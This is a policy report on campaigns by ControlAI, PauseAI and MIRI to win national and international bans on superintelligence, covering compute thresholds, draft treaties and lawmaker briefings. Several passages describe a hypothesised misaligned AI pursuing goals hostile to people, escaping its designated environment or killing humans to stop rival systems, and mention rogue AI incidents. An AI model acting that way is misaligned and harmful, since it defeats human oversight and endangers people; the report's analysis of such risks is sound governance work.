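# Advocacy strategies for winning international prohibitions on frontier AI

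## What do the campaigns want prohibited, and who runs them?

Since 2023 a small number of advocacy groups have campaigned for governments to forbid the development of superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, though several leading AI companies say they aim to. The campaigners want national laws against it and eventually a treaty that covers every country able to build it. The most prominent groups are ControlAI, a British nonprofit; PauseAI, a volunteer network that began in the Netherlands; and the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California.

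### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set changes every few months. Superintelligence would be more capable still, and campaign groups define it differently. ControlAI describes it to the public as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Courts need a more exact definition, so ControlAI's draft UK law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, refers to an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by a team at MIRI, defines it as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

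Under all of these definitions, an inspector cannot test for the prohibited property until somebody has built the system, and by then the ban has failed. Drafters therefore add limits that a developer would exceed earlier.

Some of the limits campaigners want would apply before superintelligence exists, to precursor capabilities that could lead to it. ControlAI's bill covers the computing power that training requires and the ability to break into computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. It would also make it a crime to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training other AI systems. Campaigners focus on this because AI that improves AI could set off a feedback loop too fast for anyone to supervise.

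The other kind is the compute threshold, a limit on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they point out that before training, a developer can estimate the computation, while nobody can confidently predict the model's abilities. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

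A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models over time, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 in a little over two years, and a 10^25 threshold would no longer cover it.

### Why the campaigners fear extinction, and who disagrees

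The fear stems from how developers make modern AI, using an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical parameters, called weights. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights why a model acts as it does or how it would act in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody can set them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system could therefore end up pursuing aims that leave no place for people. It might kill them deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Humanity could probably survive the other harms they expect from AI, such as mass unemployment or AI-assisted terrorism, but could not recover from this one.

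MIRI says catastrophe is the most likely result of building superhuman AI with current methods, while ControlAI says only that it could lead to extinction.

Some eminent scientists share the concern. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites repeated warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited computer scientist. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. In a survey the same year, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies.

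Dissenters object on different grounds. Peter Salib, who writes on AI and law, disputes a step in the usual argument. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) reasons that an AI able to improve itself would have the same grounds as humans for fearing a more capable successor, and so might decline to build one. If so, a sudden runaway is less likely than is assumed in most models, and there would be more time to notice and correct problems. Salib does not conclude that AI is safe, and wants regulators to pay more attention to its other risks. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, accepts the danger but doubts that prohibition can avert it permanently. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think that people could delay superintelligence to 2040 but not prevent it.

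In MIRI's case for a halt, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, because nuclear regulators and others already demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. A critic would have to show either that the probability is much lower than 10% or that a halt would bring comparable dangers. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give governments powers open to abuse.

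### The three groups

Andrea Miotti founded and directs ControlAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI* dates the group to 2023 and traces it to Conjecture, a London AI company, though the site is machine-written and its details deserve some caution. By its own count, ControlAI has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and more than 200,000 people read its weekly newsletter. It also drafts legislation, and Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, introduced its bill there in September 2026.

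Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. He now chairs its board, and Maxime Fournes runs it as chief executive. Volunteers do much of the work through national chapters, which protest, lobby and try to inform the public. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded, is a separate organisation with the same central demand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, and for most of its history it worked on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe, not on legislation. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title sums up its argument. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Two months later four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team (Aaron Scher,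 David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta) published the full draft agreement. They call its numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

### What each group asks for

ControlAI's most ambitious set of demands is *A Narrow Path*, a plan in three phases. Countries would first pass laws and create institutions strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international oversight that could survive rivalry between states. Finally, they would develop the science needed to build powerful AI under human control.

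The group has condensed this for lawmakers into policies that one country could adopt. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, a requirement that companies show before running an AI that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and a licensing system for advanced AI.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief written for use in any country, would require developers to get a licence before training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A data centre would need a licence if it can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly the capacity of 100 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Anyone building on a licensed model would need one too, though approval would be automatic if the changes add no significant capability. The brief would also prohibit some capabilities outright,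 regardless of how much compute was used in training: no AI may surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its designated environment, or improve or develop other AI systems.

That last prohibition is very broad. Read literally, it would forbid an AI company from using AI coding tools on its next model, and by 2025 some large technology companies were already reporting that AI wrote a substantial share of their code. The later UK bill is narrower, covering AI systems that set or materially shape the direction of the research without a person approving each main stage in advance.

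PauseAI's October 2024 proposal would instead prohibit by default, halting the training of any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless the developer can guarantee its safety. PauseAI (2024) counted a model as more powerful if it had over 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. By February 2025, PauseAI (2025) had dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand and asked for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". That wording stays current as AI advances, but legislators would have to decide which systems it covers. PauseAI also wants even provably safe systems to go ahead only under strong democratic control. If the problem of controlling AI turns out to be unsolvable, it wants nobody ever to train systems this powerful.

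MIRI proposes the strictest limits. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which ControlAI would start requiring a licence, and would require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below current practice to leave a margin for algorithmic progress, and they would also restrict research into better algorithms. People could keep using existing AI services.

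| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it would allow, and on what terms | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI) | Development of superintelligence by anyone | Work on AI that stays under human control | At least 20 years |
| Policy brief for any country (ControlAI) | AI that surpasses humans in general tasks, escapes its environment or improves other AI | Training above 10^25 FLOP with a licence | No end date |
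| Proposal for a global pause (PauseAI) | Training of the most powerful general AI; in the 2024 version, anything above GPT-4 level | Narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer | Until developers can do it safely and under democratic control |
| Draft international agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that advances toward superintelligence | Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP with approval; existing models | Until the dangers have passed, possibly decades |

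The proposals all focus on development, unlike some of the precedents campaigners cite. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* uses the ban on blinding laser weapons as evidence that the world can outlaw a dangerous technology by treaty. The protocol on those weapons forbids using or transferring them, but as Scher and colleagues observe, it is not meant to keep everyone from testing one or making one by accident. A superintelligence treaty would have to do that, because campaigners believe the danger begins when the system exists.

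### What the proposals mean for open weights

A developer releases open weights when it publishes a model's trained parameters. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and nobody can recall it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* explains that copies spread quickly and that removing the safeguards takes little money or expertise; thousands of these "uncensored" versions are available for download. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing their release.

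Neither ControlAI's brief nor PauseAI's proposal mentions open weights by name, but both would restrict them. If the law forbids training models above a given threshold, there are no lawful models above it to publish. A licensing law would likewise rule out publishing unlicensed models, and the regulator could make closed distribution a condition of the licence.

Other clauses bear more directly on the release of model weights. ControlAI's brief would require developers to have a safety case, a robust argument that the AI will not use its dangerous capabilities. That argument seems hard to make for a model that anyone can retrain. The brief would also let the regulator delete the AI systems of developers who break the prohibitions, and the UK bill would require courts to order the destruction of model weights and every copy after a conviction. Such an order could work against a company that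 keeps its weights on its own servers, but it could not reach copies in other countries once the weights are public. PauseAI wants an international agency to approve each deployment, which would presumably include publishing weights. It also suggests limits on publishing training algorithms, enforced the way states enforce bans on other illegal information.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released, and accept that no treaty can stop people from using those. They argue that a treaty can prevent large modifications, so they would ban further training of older models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, which would take 16 H100 chips more than two months. This would hinder attempts to turn an old open model into a much stronger one, but it would not prevent the removal of safeguards, which takes far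 less computation. Their draft treaty also forbids publishing research in banned areas.

Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, respectively. MIRI's rule would prohibit training any new model on that scale, open or closed. ControlAI's brief would not have required a training licence for either, though its prohibitions on particular capabilities would still apply. *Beyond the Binary* instead proposes deciding how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context. This tiered system would allow more models to be released, but it depends on testers finding the dangers beforehand because a release can't be undone.

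### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty passes through several stages before it has full legal effect. Governments negotiate a text, and their representatives sign it. Signing signals an intention to join and, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Each state then ratifies by giving its formal consent, usually after domestic approval; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. The treaty enters into force when it meets the conditions in its text, often a minimum number of ratifications.

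Negotiating a treaty can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START I, which cut their long-range nuclear arsenals, on and off for nine years before signing it in 1991, and it entered into force in 1994. Treaties usually place duties on states, not directly on companies, so governments also have to pass their own laws. The US Congress did this for chemical weapons in 1998, after the US had ratified the convention banning them.

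A treaty binds only states that consent to it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, nearly every state in the world, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, withdrew and then tested one. A non-member can still accept the rules, as Taiwan does by letting international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement with Taiwan for AI, because its factories make most of the world's AI chips.

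Parties can usually withdraw from a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. MIRI's draft would require 12 months, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. The drafters acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal clauses they could readily find in past treaties. PauseAI wants all 193 members of the United Nations to sign, and each government would still have to ratify.

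## How does each group expect a proposal to become law?

All three groups want an international prohibition that governments enforce, but they start with different people. ControlAI begins with individual lawmakers, and PauseAI begins by recruiting as many members of the public as it can. MIRI mainly tries to reach the leaders and officials of the major powers, both in person and through public opinion.

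### ControlAI: one lawmaker at a time

ControlAI believes that most lawmakers have never heard the case for banning superintelligence, let alone rejected it. Its staff often brief politicians who know nothing of the extinction argument beforehand and who leave the meeting as supporters, according to ControlAI (2026). Its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), has a simple core. Campaigners write policies, take them to everyone with a part in democratic decisions, from legislators and ministers to civil servants and journalists, and ask each person to take a position. If all goes well, events follow in this order:

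1. ControlAI's staff, and any citizens who copy their method, brief lawmakers and officials on the risk.
2. Lawmakers back the campaign in public, for example by signing a statement, speaking in a debate or proposing an amendment. Each supporter makes it easier for the next to come forward.
3. National parliaments ban the development of superintelligence and restrict its precursors.
4. Enough governments form a coalition that treats the development of superintelligence as a severe threat to national security.
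5. The coalition concludes an international agreement modelled on those against the spread of nuclear weapons, and enforces it with inspections, shared monitoring and sanctions.

ControlAI puts national laws before the treaty because it expects each country that acts to make others more likely to follow. It puts awareness first because a real ban would require money, diplomatic effort and years of attention from governments. In its view, only countries that take the danger at least as seriously as nuclear war would sustain that commitment when their politics or economies changed.

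In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised the DIP, divides the work with each person into four stages: win their attention, inform them, persuade them and get them to act. He claims that persuasion is the easiest stage, because people already want to stay alive, and that ControlAI more or less skips it. Winning attention takes cold emails to politicians and advertising to the public. Getting representatives to act is hard because each has little power alone, so campaigners must find something specific for each one to do.

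ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* lists four properties of a good plan. It should be strategic, meaning that completing every step would solve the whole problem without leaving the hardest part to someone unnamed. It should be public, so that campaigners tell politicians and voters the same things they tell each other. It should be scalable, meaning that it keeps improving with more people and money, whereas a plan to place trusted people in influential jobs soon runs out of jobs. It should also be democratic, working through elected institutions rather than trying to bypass them.

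The strategic criterion concerns what a plan would achieve if every step succeeded, regardless of how likely the steps are. It therefore ranks a complete plan with a tiny chance of success above a partial one that reliably lowers the risk a little, which is not obviously right. ControlAI has firmer evidence that its briefings scale. With one staff member in each country, it increased the number of lawmakers it had briefed across Canada and Germany from about 50 to more than 100 in two months in early 2026. This doesn't show whether laws will follow.

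The path to law looks weakest where public support has to turn into legislation. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* sorts policymakers into four levels: those who know that serious people see a big problem, those who are convinced themselves, those who actively work on it, and those who champion it. A briefing might take someone to the second level in an hour. A bill against a rich industry needs champions who will work on it for years and accept some damage to their careers. A commenter on Alfour's essay similarly argued that attention and information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires lawmakers who share the underlying worldview. Alfour replied that he wants a sequence of political acts that anyone can verify, each harder and more important than the last.

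In September 2026 the campaign reached one of its harder steps, when more than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Alex Sobel's bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). One refusal is weak evidence, since few campaigns win the first time they ask. It would be a worse sign if signatories stayed away from a politically risky vote, or if the lists of signatories kept growing for several years while no government adopted a ban. If nearly every member of a parliament had been briefed and the parliament still did nothing, that would also count against ControlAI's diagnosis, because lack of awareness could not then have been the main obstacle.

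### PauseAI: a movement too large to ignore

Unlike ControlAI, PauseAI wants an international pause without waiting for national ones. It does not expect any country to pause alone, because whoever builds the most powerful AI stands to gain money and strategic advantage. It thinks most experts and voters already agree with it, but that people lack urgency because they underestimate how fast AI is improving and find it hard to take in how bad the outcome could be.

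PauseAI expects volunteers to act first. They set up local groups and hold protests, which attract press coverage and more volunteers. They also write to politicians, meet them and stay in touch, asking for a place on the political agenda and a draft treaty. As public support grows, politicians should come to feel responsible for the problem. A small group of governments would then open negotiations, probably at a summit, and others would join later. PauseAI cites as precedents the ban on blinding laser weapons and the treaty on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

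PauseAI also describes a shortcut through the supply chain for AI chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that developers use for training, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI reasons that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause, so volunteers should lobby these companies and the governments with leverage over them. This probably overstates the effect, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. A company also seems unlikely to give up most of its sales unless a government ordered it to, and the governments that could do so have the same reasons to race that PauseAI describes.

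The organisation behind this plan, PauseAI Global, describes itself as a federation of chapters with a common message. PauseAI's *Growth strategy* relies on face-to-face contact at local socials, lectures and protests. National chapters can apply to the global body for small grants, according to PauseAI's *National groups*, but it encourages them to raise their own money as well. PauseAI's goal is a treaty, and its funding plans listed a press director and a policy director with expertise in international law among the people it would hire if it had more money.

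PauseAI UK, the British chapter of PauseAI, holds that large numbers of citizens openly demanding a pause will create the political momentum for one. The weakest part of this plan is the growth it requires. In one scenario the chapter has sketched, its protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister has to commit to opening negotiations on a global pause. Its largest march, organised with another group in February 2026, drew about 300 people. At that rate of growth, reaching a million would take nearly twelve doublings, or until about the end of 2032. A commenter compared this with a forecast, attributed to the AI Futures Project, that AI will outperform top human experts in February 2029. By then the marches would have reached only about 10,000 people.

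Movements sometimes grow in jumps, for instance after an accident, so the arithmetic is not a prediction. But if attendance stays in the hundreds or low thousands through a year of alarming news about AI, the plan is failing by its own standard. It could also fail even if it drew the crowds it aims for. About a million people marched in London in February 2003 against war with Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the next month. A British prime minister who yielded to protesters could only open talks, and a pause would still depend on the United States and China.

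*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a gathering where PauseAI activists trained and then met American politicians. They asked for a treaty between the US and China to halt frontier AI, public statements about extinction risk, and support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill on testing advanced AI systems. The mix of requests seems deliberate, since a legislator who thinks the treaty is fanciful can still vote for the bill.

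### MIRI: have the text ready when leaders want it

MIRI turned to politics after ChatGPT and the public debate that followed. It explained in 2024 that policymakers were discussing extinction far more than before and that governments seemed more likely to act. Its aim became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. Its communications and governance teams do this work.

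The governance team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They could continue with light regulation, much as today. The US could race to build advanced AI and try to control its development worldwide. Countries could hold each other back with threats of sabotage. The team judges that these three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe and favours the fourth, which it calls Off Switch and Halt.

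MIRI asks governments to build an Off Switch now, which is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development across borders. MIRI expects governments to use it to carry out a coordinated halt at some point in the future. Separating these two stages matters politically, because a government could agree to track AI chips without having decided that it will ever stop anyone from using them.

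To reach that point, the communications team has to persuade leaders and voters to take the danger seriously. Its main tool in 2025 was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller, and interviews about it reached millions of people. MIRI's *Take Action* argues that leaders respond to their constituents, so public demand for a halt makes officials more willing to consider one. MIRI's staff also speak to officials directly. In late 2025 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about verification.

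When leaders decide to act, they will need a plan. MIRI (2025) wanted to turn its research into "shovel-ready packages" for politicians that would answer practical questions, such as what a legislature could do today with more or less political will, and which laws chip monitoring would need. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most developed piece so far. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and hoped to grow, but its year-end appeal raised just over $1.8 million from donors and a $1.6 million matching grant, short of its $6 million target.

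In 2026 MIRI shifted some of its attention from producing its own arguments to the daily news. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily commentary service that also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content, which MIRI hopes will lead readers interested in those subjects to read about extinction risk. MIRI also published an opinion article in The Hill urging the US government to lead a global halt. By autumn MIRI was telling its supporters that the global conversation had begun. It cited the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, a series of incidents with rogue AI, and calls from AI company chiefs and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. It also updated a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of international governance of AI.

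The plan depends most heavily on the assumption that leaders who understand superintelligence will want to stop it, but they may want to build it first. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the US was well ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MIRI would reply that he has not grasped the central claim, which is that nobody could control superintelligence once they had built it. That may be right, but it means that leaders can learn about the power of superintelligence before they learn about its danger, and then raising awareness could speed up the race.

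MIRI reported that members of the US Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, but said it remained to be seen how much action would follow. The clearest evidence of failure would be a US or Chinese leader who publicly accepted that superintelligence could kill everyone and carried on regardless. A nearer test is whether any government takes up even the chip-monitoring part of MIRI's proposals before the alarm of autumn 2026 passes. If none does, it becomes harder to believe that a lack of finished text was holding anybody back.

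### Whether to ask for the whole thing

All three groups say openly that they want to stop superintelligence because it could cause extinction. Many people who share this fear are more guarded. They argue for starting with proposals inside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking eccentric.

Alfour attacks that caution in his essay. Before the DIP began, he writes, many experts told ControlAI that it could not raise extinction or binding regulation with politicians, and some advised it to campaign on current problems. By February 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and 112 had signed its statement, which Alfour takes as proof that the experts were wrong. He explains why so few others had tried by describing a pattern he calls the Spectre, in which people who worry about extinction find respectable alternatives to telling the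 public. An investor can fund Anthropic, an engineer can join an AI company's safety team, and a policy specialist can work at a think tank that rarely mentions extinction to officials. Alfour attributes this pattern to fear, a community that rewards clever plans, and the self-interest of people with ties to AI companies, rather than to any one person.

ControlAI criticises METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, for a plan that ends when the testers report their findings, with nothing obliging a company or government to act on them. It also criticises Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, for trying to put people it trusts in positions of power. ControlAI says the funder gave OpenAI a grant in exchange for a board seat and spent more than $80 million to found a think tank, CSET, whose fellows went on to work in the Biden administration. ControlAI calls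 this undemocratic because citizens had no say in it and nobody told them about the danger. Supporters of such grants would say that governments need expert staff and that most advisers never control anything.

Defenders of the testers can fairly reply that a prohibition would need tests. ControlAI's policy brief would require developers to show that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities, and a regulator could hardly judge that without the kind of tests METR develops. Evidence from testers also helps the campaign now. A critic in the comments on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* looked for public remarks by five of the MPs who had signed and found only one speech about superintelligence. The speaker, Ben Lake, spent much of it on experiments by the testing group Apollo. Another commenter thought that lawmakers would dismiss a campaign that had no record of failed safety research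 to point to. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats measuring risk and restraining development as separate abilities that society needs together. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

The same critic argued that Alfour had not shown his approach to be better than the smaller steps he disparages, such as more funding for the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. Alfour answered that the essay was about many organisations avoiding the subject of extinction, and was not a report on ControlAI's effectiveness. He considers it dishonest for people who believe in that risk to work on AI policy without making their belief clear.

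That reply separates two questions that the argument tends to run together, which are whether campaigners should tell politicians everything they fear and which law they should ask for first. The success of the briefings suggests that campaigners can share all their fears and still get a hearing. But ControlAI has not always asked for a full ban. The UK statement that the 112 lawmakers signed warns of extinction and says that superintelligence would compromise security, but it calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", so a lawmaker could sign it and still oppose a prohibition. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI now asks for an outright prohibition.

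### The case for going gradually

Gradualists often accept that the danger is serious. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on superintelligence in September 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited them with confronting the risk but did not endorse the bill. He told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He does not oppose international limits, and three weeks earlier he had called on Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal on AI.

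One version of the measured approach favors steps worth taking even if the danger turns out smaller than campaigners fear. In 2026 the think tank IFP published 23 such ideas for addressing the risks of automating AI research (Clark, *Import AI 468*, 2026). ControlAI wants to outlaw much of that research, while IFP's proposals would give governments more options for dealing with it. Another version is quiet diplomacy. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where they tested ideas and looked for common ground on the loss of control over AI, and they call this the foundation for serious talks between governments. Such work is hard to do in public and therefore hard to reconcile with ControlAI's second criterion, but a treaty between rivals will probably need some of it.

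By contrast, MIRI argues that half-measures will not add up to a solution. It observed in its 2024 communications strategy that policymakers deal mostly in compromise and build coalitions by trading concessions. That works for a budget, where half of what you wanted is still worth having. But MIRI believes that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of frontier development will prevent disaster, so it expects a bargain that allowed half of it to continue to fail. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the risks of AI, defends the full demand on different grounds. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the harm from too much regulation tiny beside the harm from too little, and thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to forget to restart it. Her argument depends on a substantial probability of catastrophe. Somebody who puts that probability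 at one in a million would weigh the lost medicines and economic growth quite differently.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, proposes reforming institutions and investing in resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive more slowly, at the pace at which people and organisations change. Unlike the measured approach, this is not a gradual route to a ban. Campaigners for a ban would object that nobody recovers from extinction. The disagreement is therefore about whether a dangerous system would do its damage over years, while courts, companies and security services adjusted, or too fast for them to adjust.

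If small steps do lead to larger ones, lawmakers who vote for mandatory testing would later support stricter limits, and governments would use the powers they had acquired. If ministers instead gave testing laws as the reason for refusing anything more, MIRI's suspicion of compromise would look justified.

### Who stops first

Even people who want a global halt disagree about whether anyone should stop before the others do. Casar told reporters that some critics, including people in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause in the US without an international agreement. PauseAI has doubts about local pauses for similar reasons, while ControlAI wants countries to go ahead and legislate.

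In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue for pausing AI research as soon as possible. They think that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the US cannot get the time it needs by slowing down on its own. They would pause to buy time and to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. They were replying to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

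A related dispute began in November 2026 over whether campaigners should press individual companies to stop on their own. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a campaign for a global pause but objected to people who push mainly for what he called SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that people building something that might kill everyone should need a very good reason to continue, and thought the two sides differed less in practice than it seemed. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a limited version in which a company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to safety work and products, and starts again if its rivals don't follow. He doubts that a promise to pause once others do is easier to get, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence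 about its competitors, which companies seldom do.

The campaigners see a voluntary pause as at best a beginning, since the company that announces it can also end it. Casar said of the industry's existing promises that no other industry gets to set its rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

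## What does briefing lawmakers achieve, and what does a signature mean?

ControlAI's plan depends on lawmakers taking public positions, which it has sought for longest in the UK. By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its campaign statement, which warns of extinction from AI. Whether the signatures show support for a ban depends on how ControlAI won them, who signed and what the text commits signatories to.

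### How a briefing works

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, has described the method in two essays. The team first looked for lawmakers with a known interest in AI, but that was slow, so it began writing to the rest as well, and more of them agreed to meet than expected. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) recommends following up relentlessly when lawmakers don't reply, and asking at the end of each meeting whether a colleague might be interested.

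A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. They start by handing over a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company chiefs called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and they let the lawmaker read the names. They do this because little-known campaigners who asserted that AI could kill everyone would have to prove it. They then explain the signatories' main worry, that developers train AI systems without understanding how those systems work. They bring newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety first. At the end, they ask the lawmaker to sign.

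Most of the lawmakers know little about AI before they are briefed. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with it, usually from using a chatbot for small tasks. MPs have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian was confident that company boards would stop any product that posed unacceptable risks. Others suspect the heads of AI companies of exaggerating the danger to attract investors, and the briefers respond by pointing to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks.

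This inexperience probably makes lawmakers easier to persuade, and it may make their support less firm. They often hear from technology companies about the benefits of AI, but few are likely to have heard an informed critic of the extinction argument. A second briefing, from such a critic, would test their conviction better by showing how many kept their names on the list, but nobody seems to have tried this.

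Experts had advised ControlAI against raising extinction, and the MPs and staffers who saw its first draft said nobody would sign a text containing the word. The team kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by December 2025.

### From the first email to an act of Parliament

ControlAI describes its work as a five-step funnel: cold outreach, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action. The fullest count for each step comes from lgonza (a username) and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, which trains volunteers in ControlAI's method. By early May 2026, about three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings and collected the 125 signatures. The briefings had also led to 20 public statements about extinction risk, two debates in the House of Lords, and an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs, to a government bill.

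Even if each of the 20 statements came from a different signatory, only about one in six signatories had gone on to speak out. Those who did tended to go further than the text they had signed. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a Lords debate on 29 January 2026 by asking what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and he thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Alex Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input in March and introduced the bill to ban superintelligence in September. A handful of committed people may matter more to the campaign than another hundred signatures, though ControlAI could not have known in advance who they would be.

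### Where the signatures came from

According to lgonza and a co-author, about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so around 47 of the 125 signatures must have come some other way.

The share of signatories who did not need a meeting to persuade them is probably higher than the roughly 38% from the first calculation, because some meetings were follow-ups and others included only staff. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez counts 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 of them with lawmakers themselves. At a rate of 48.5%, those 126 would have yielded about 61 signatures. The campaign already had 112, so the share would be about 46%.

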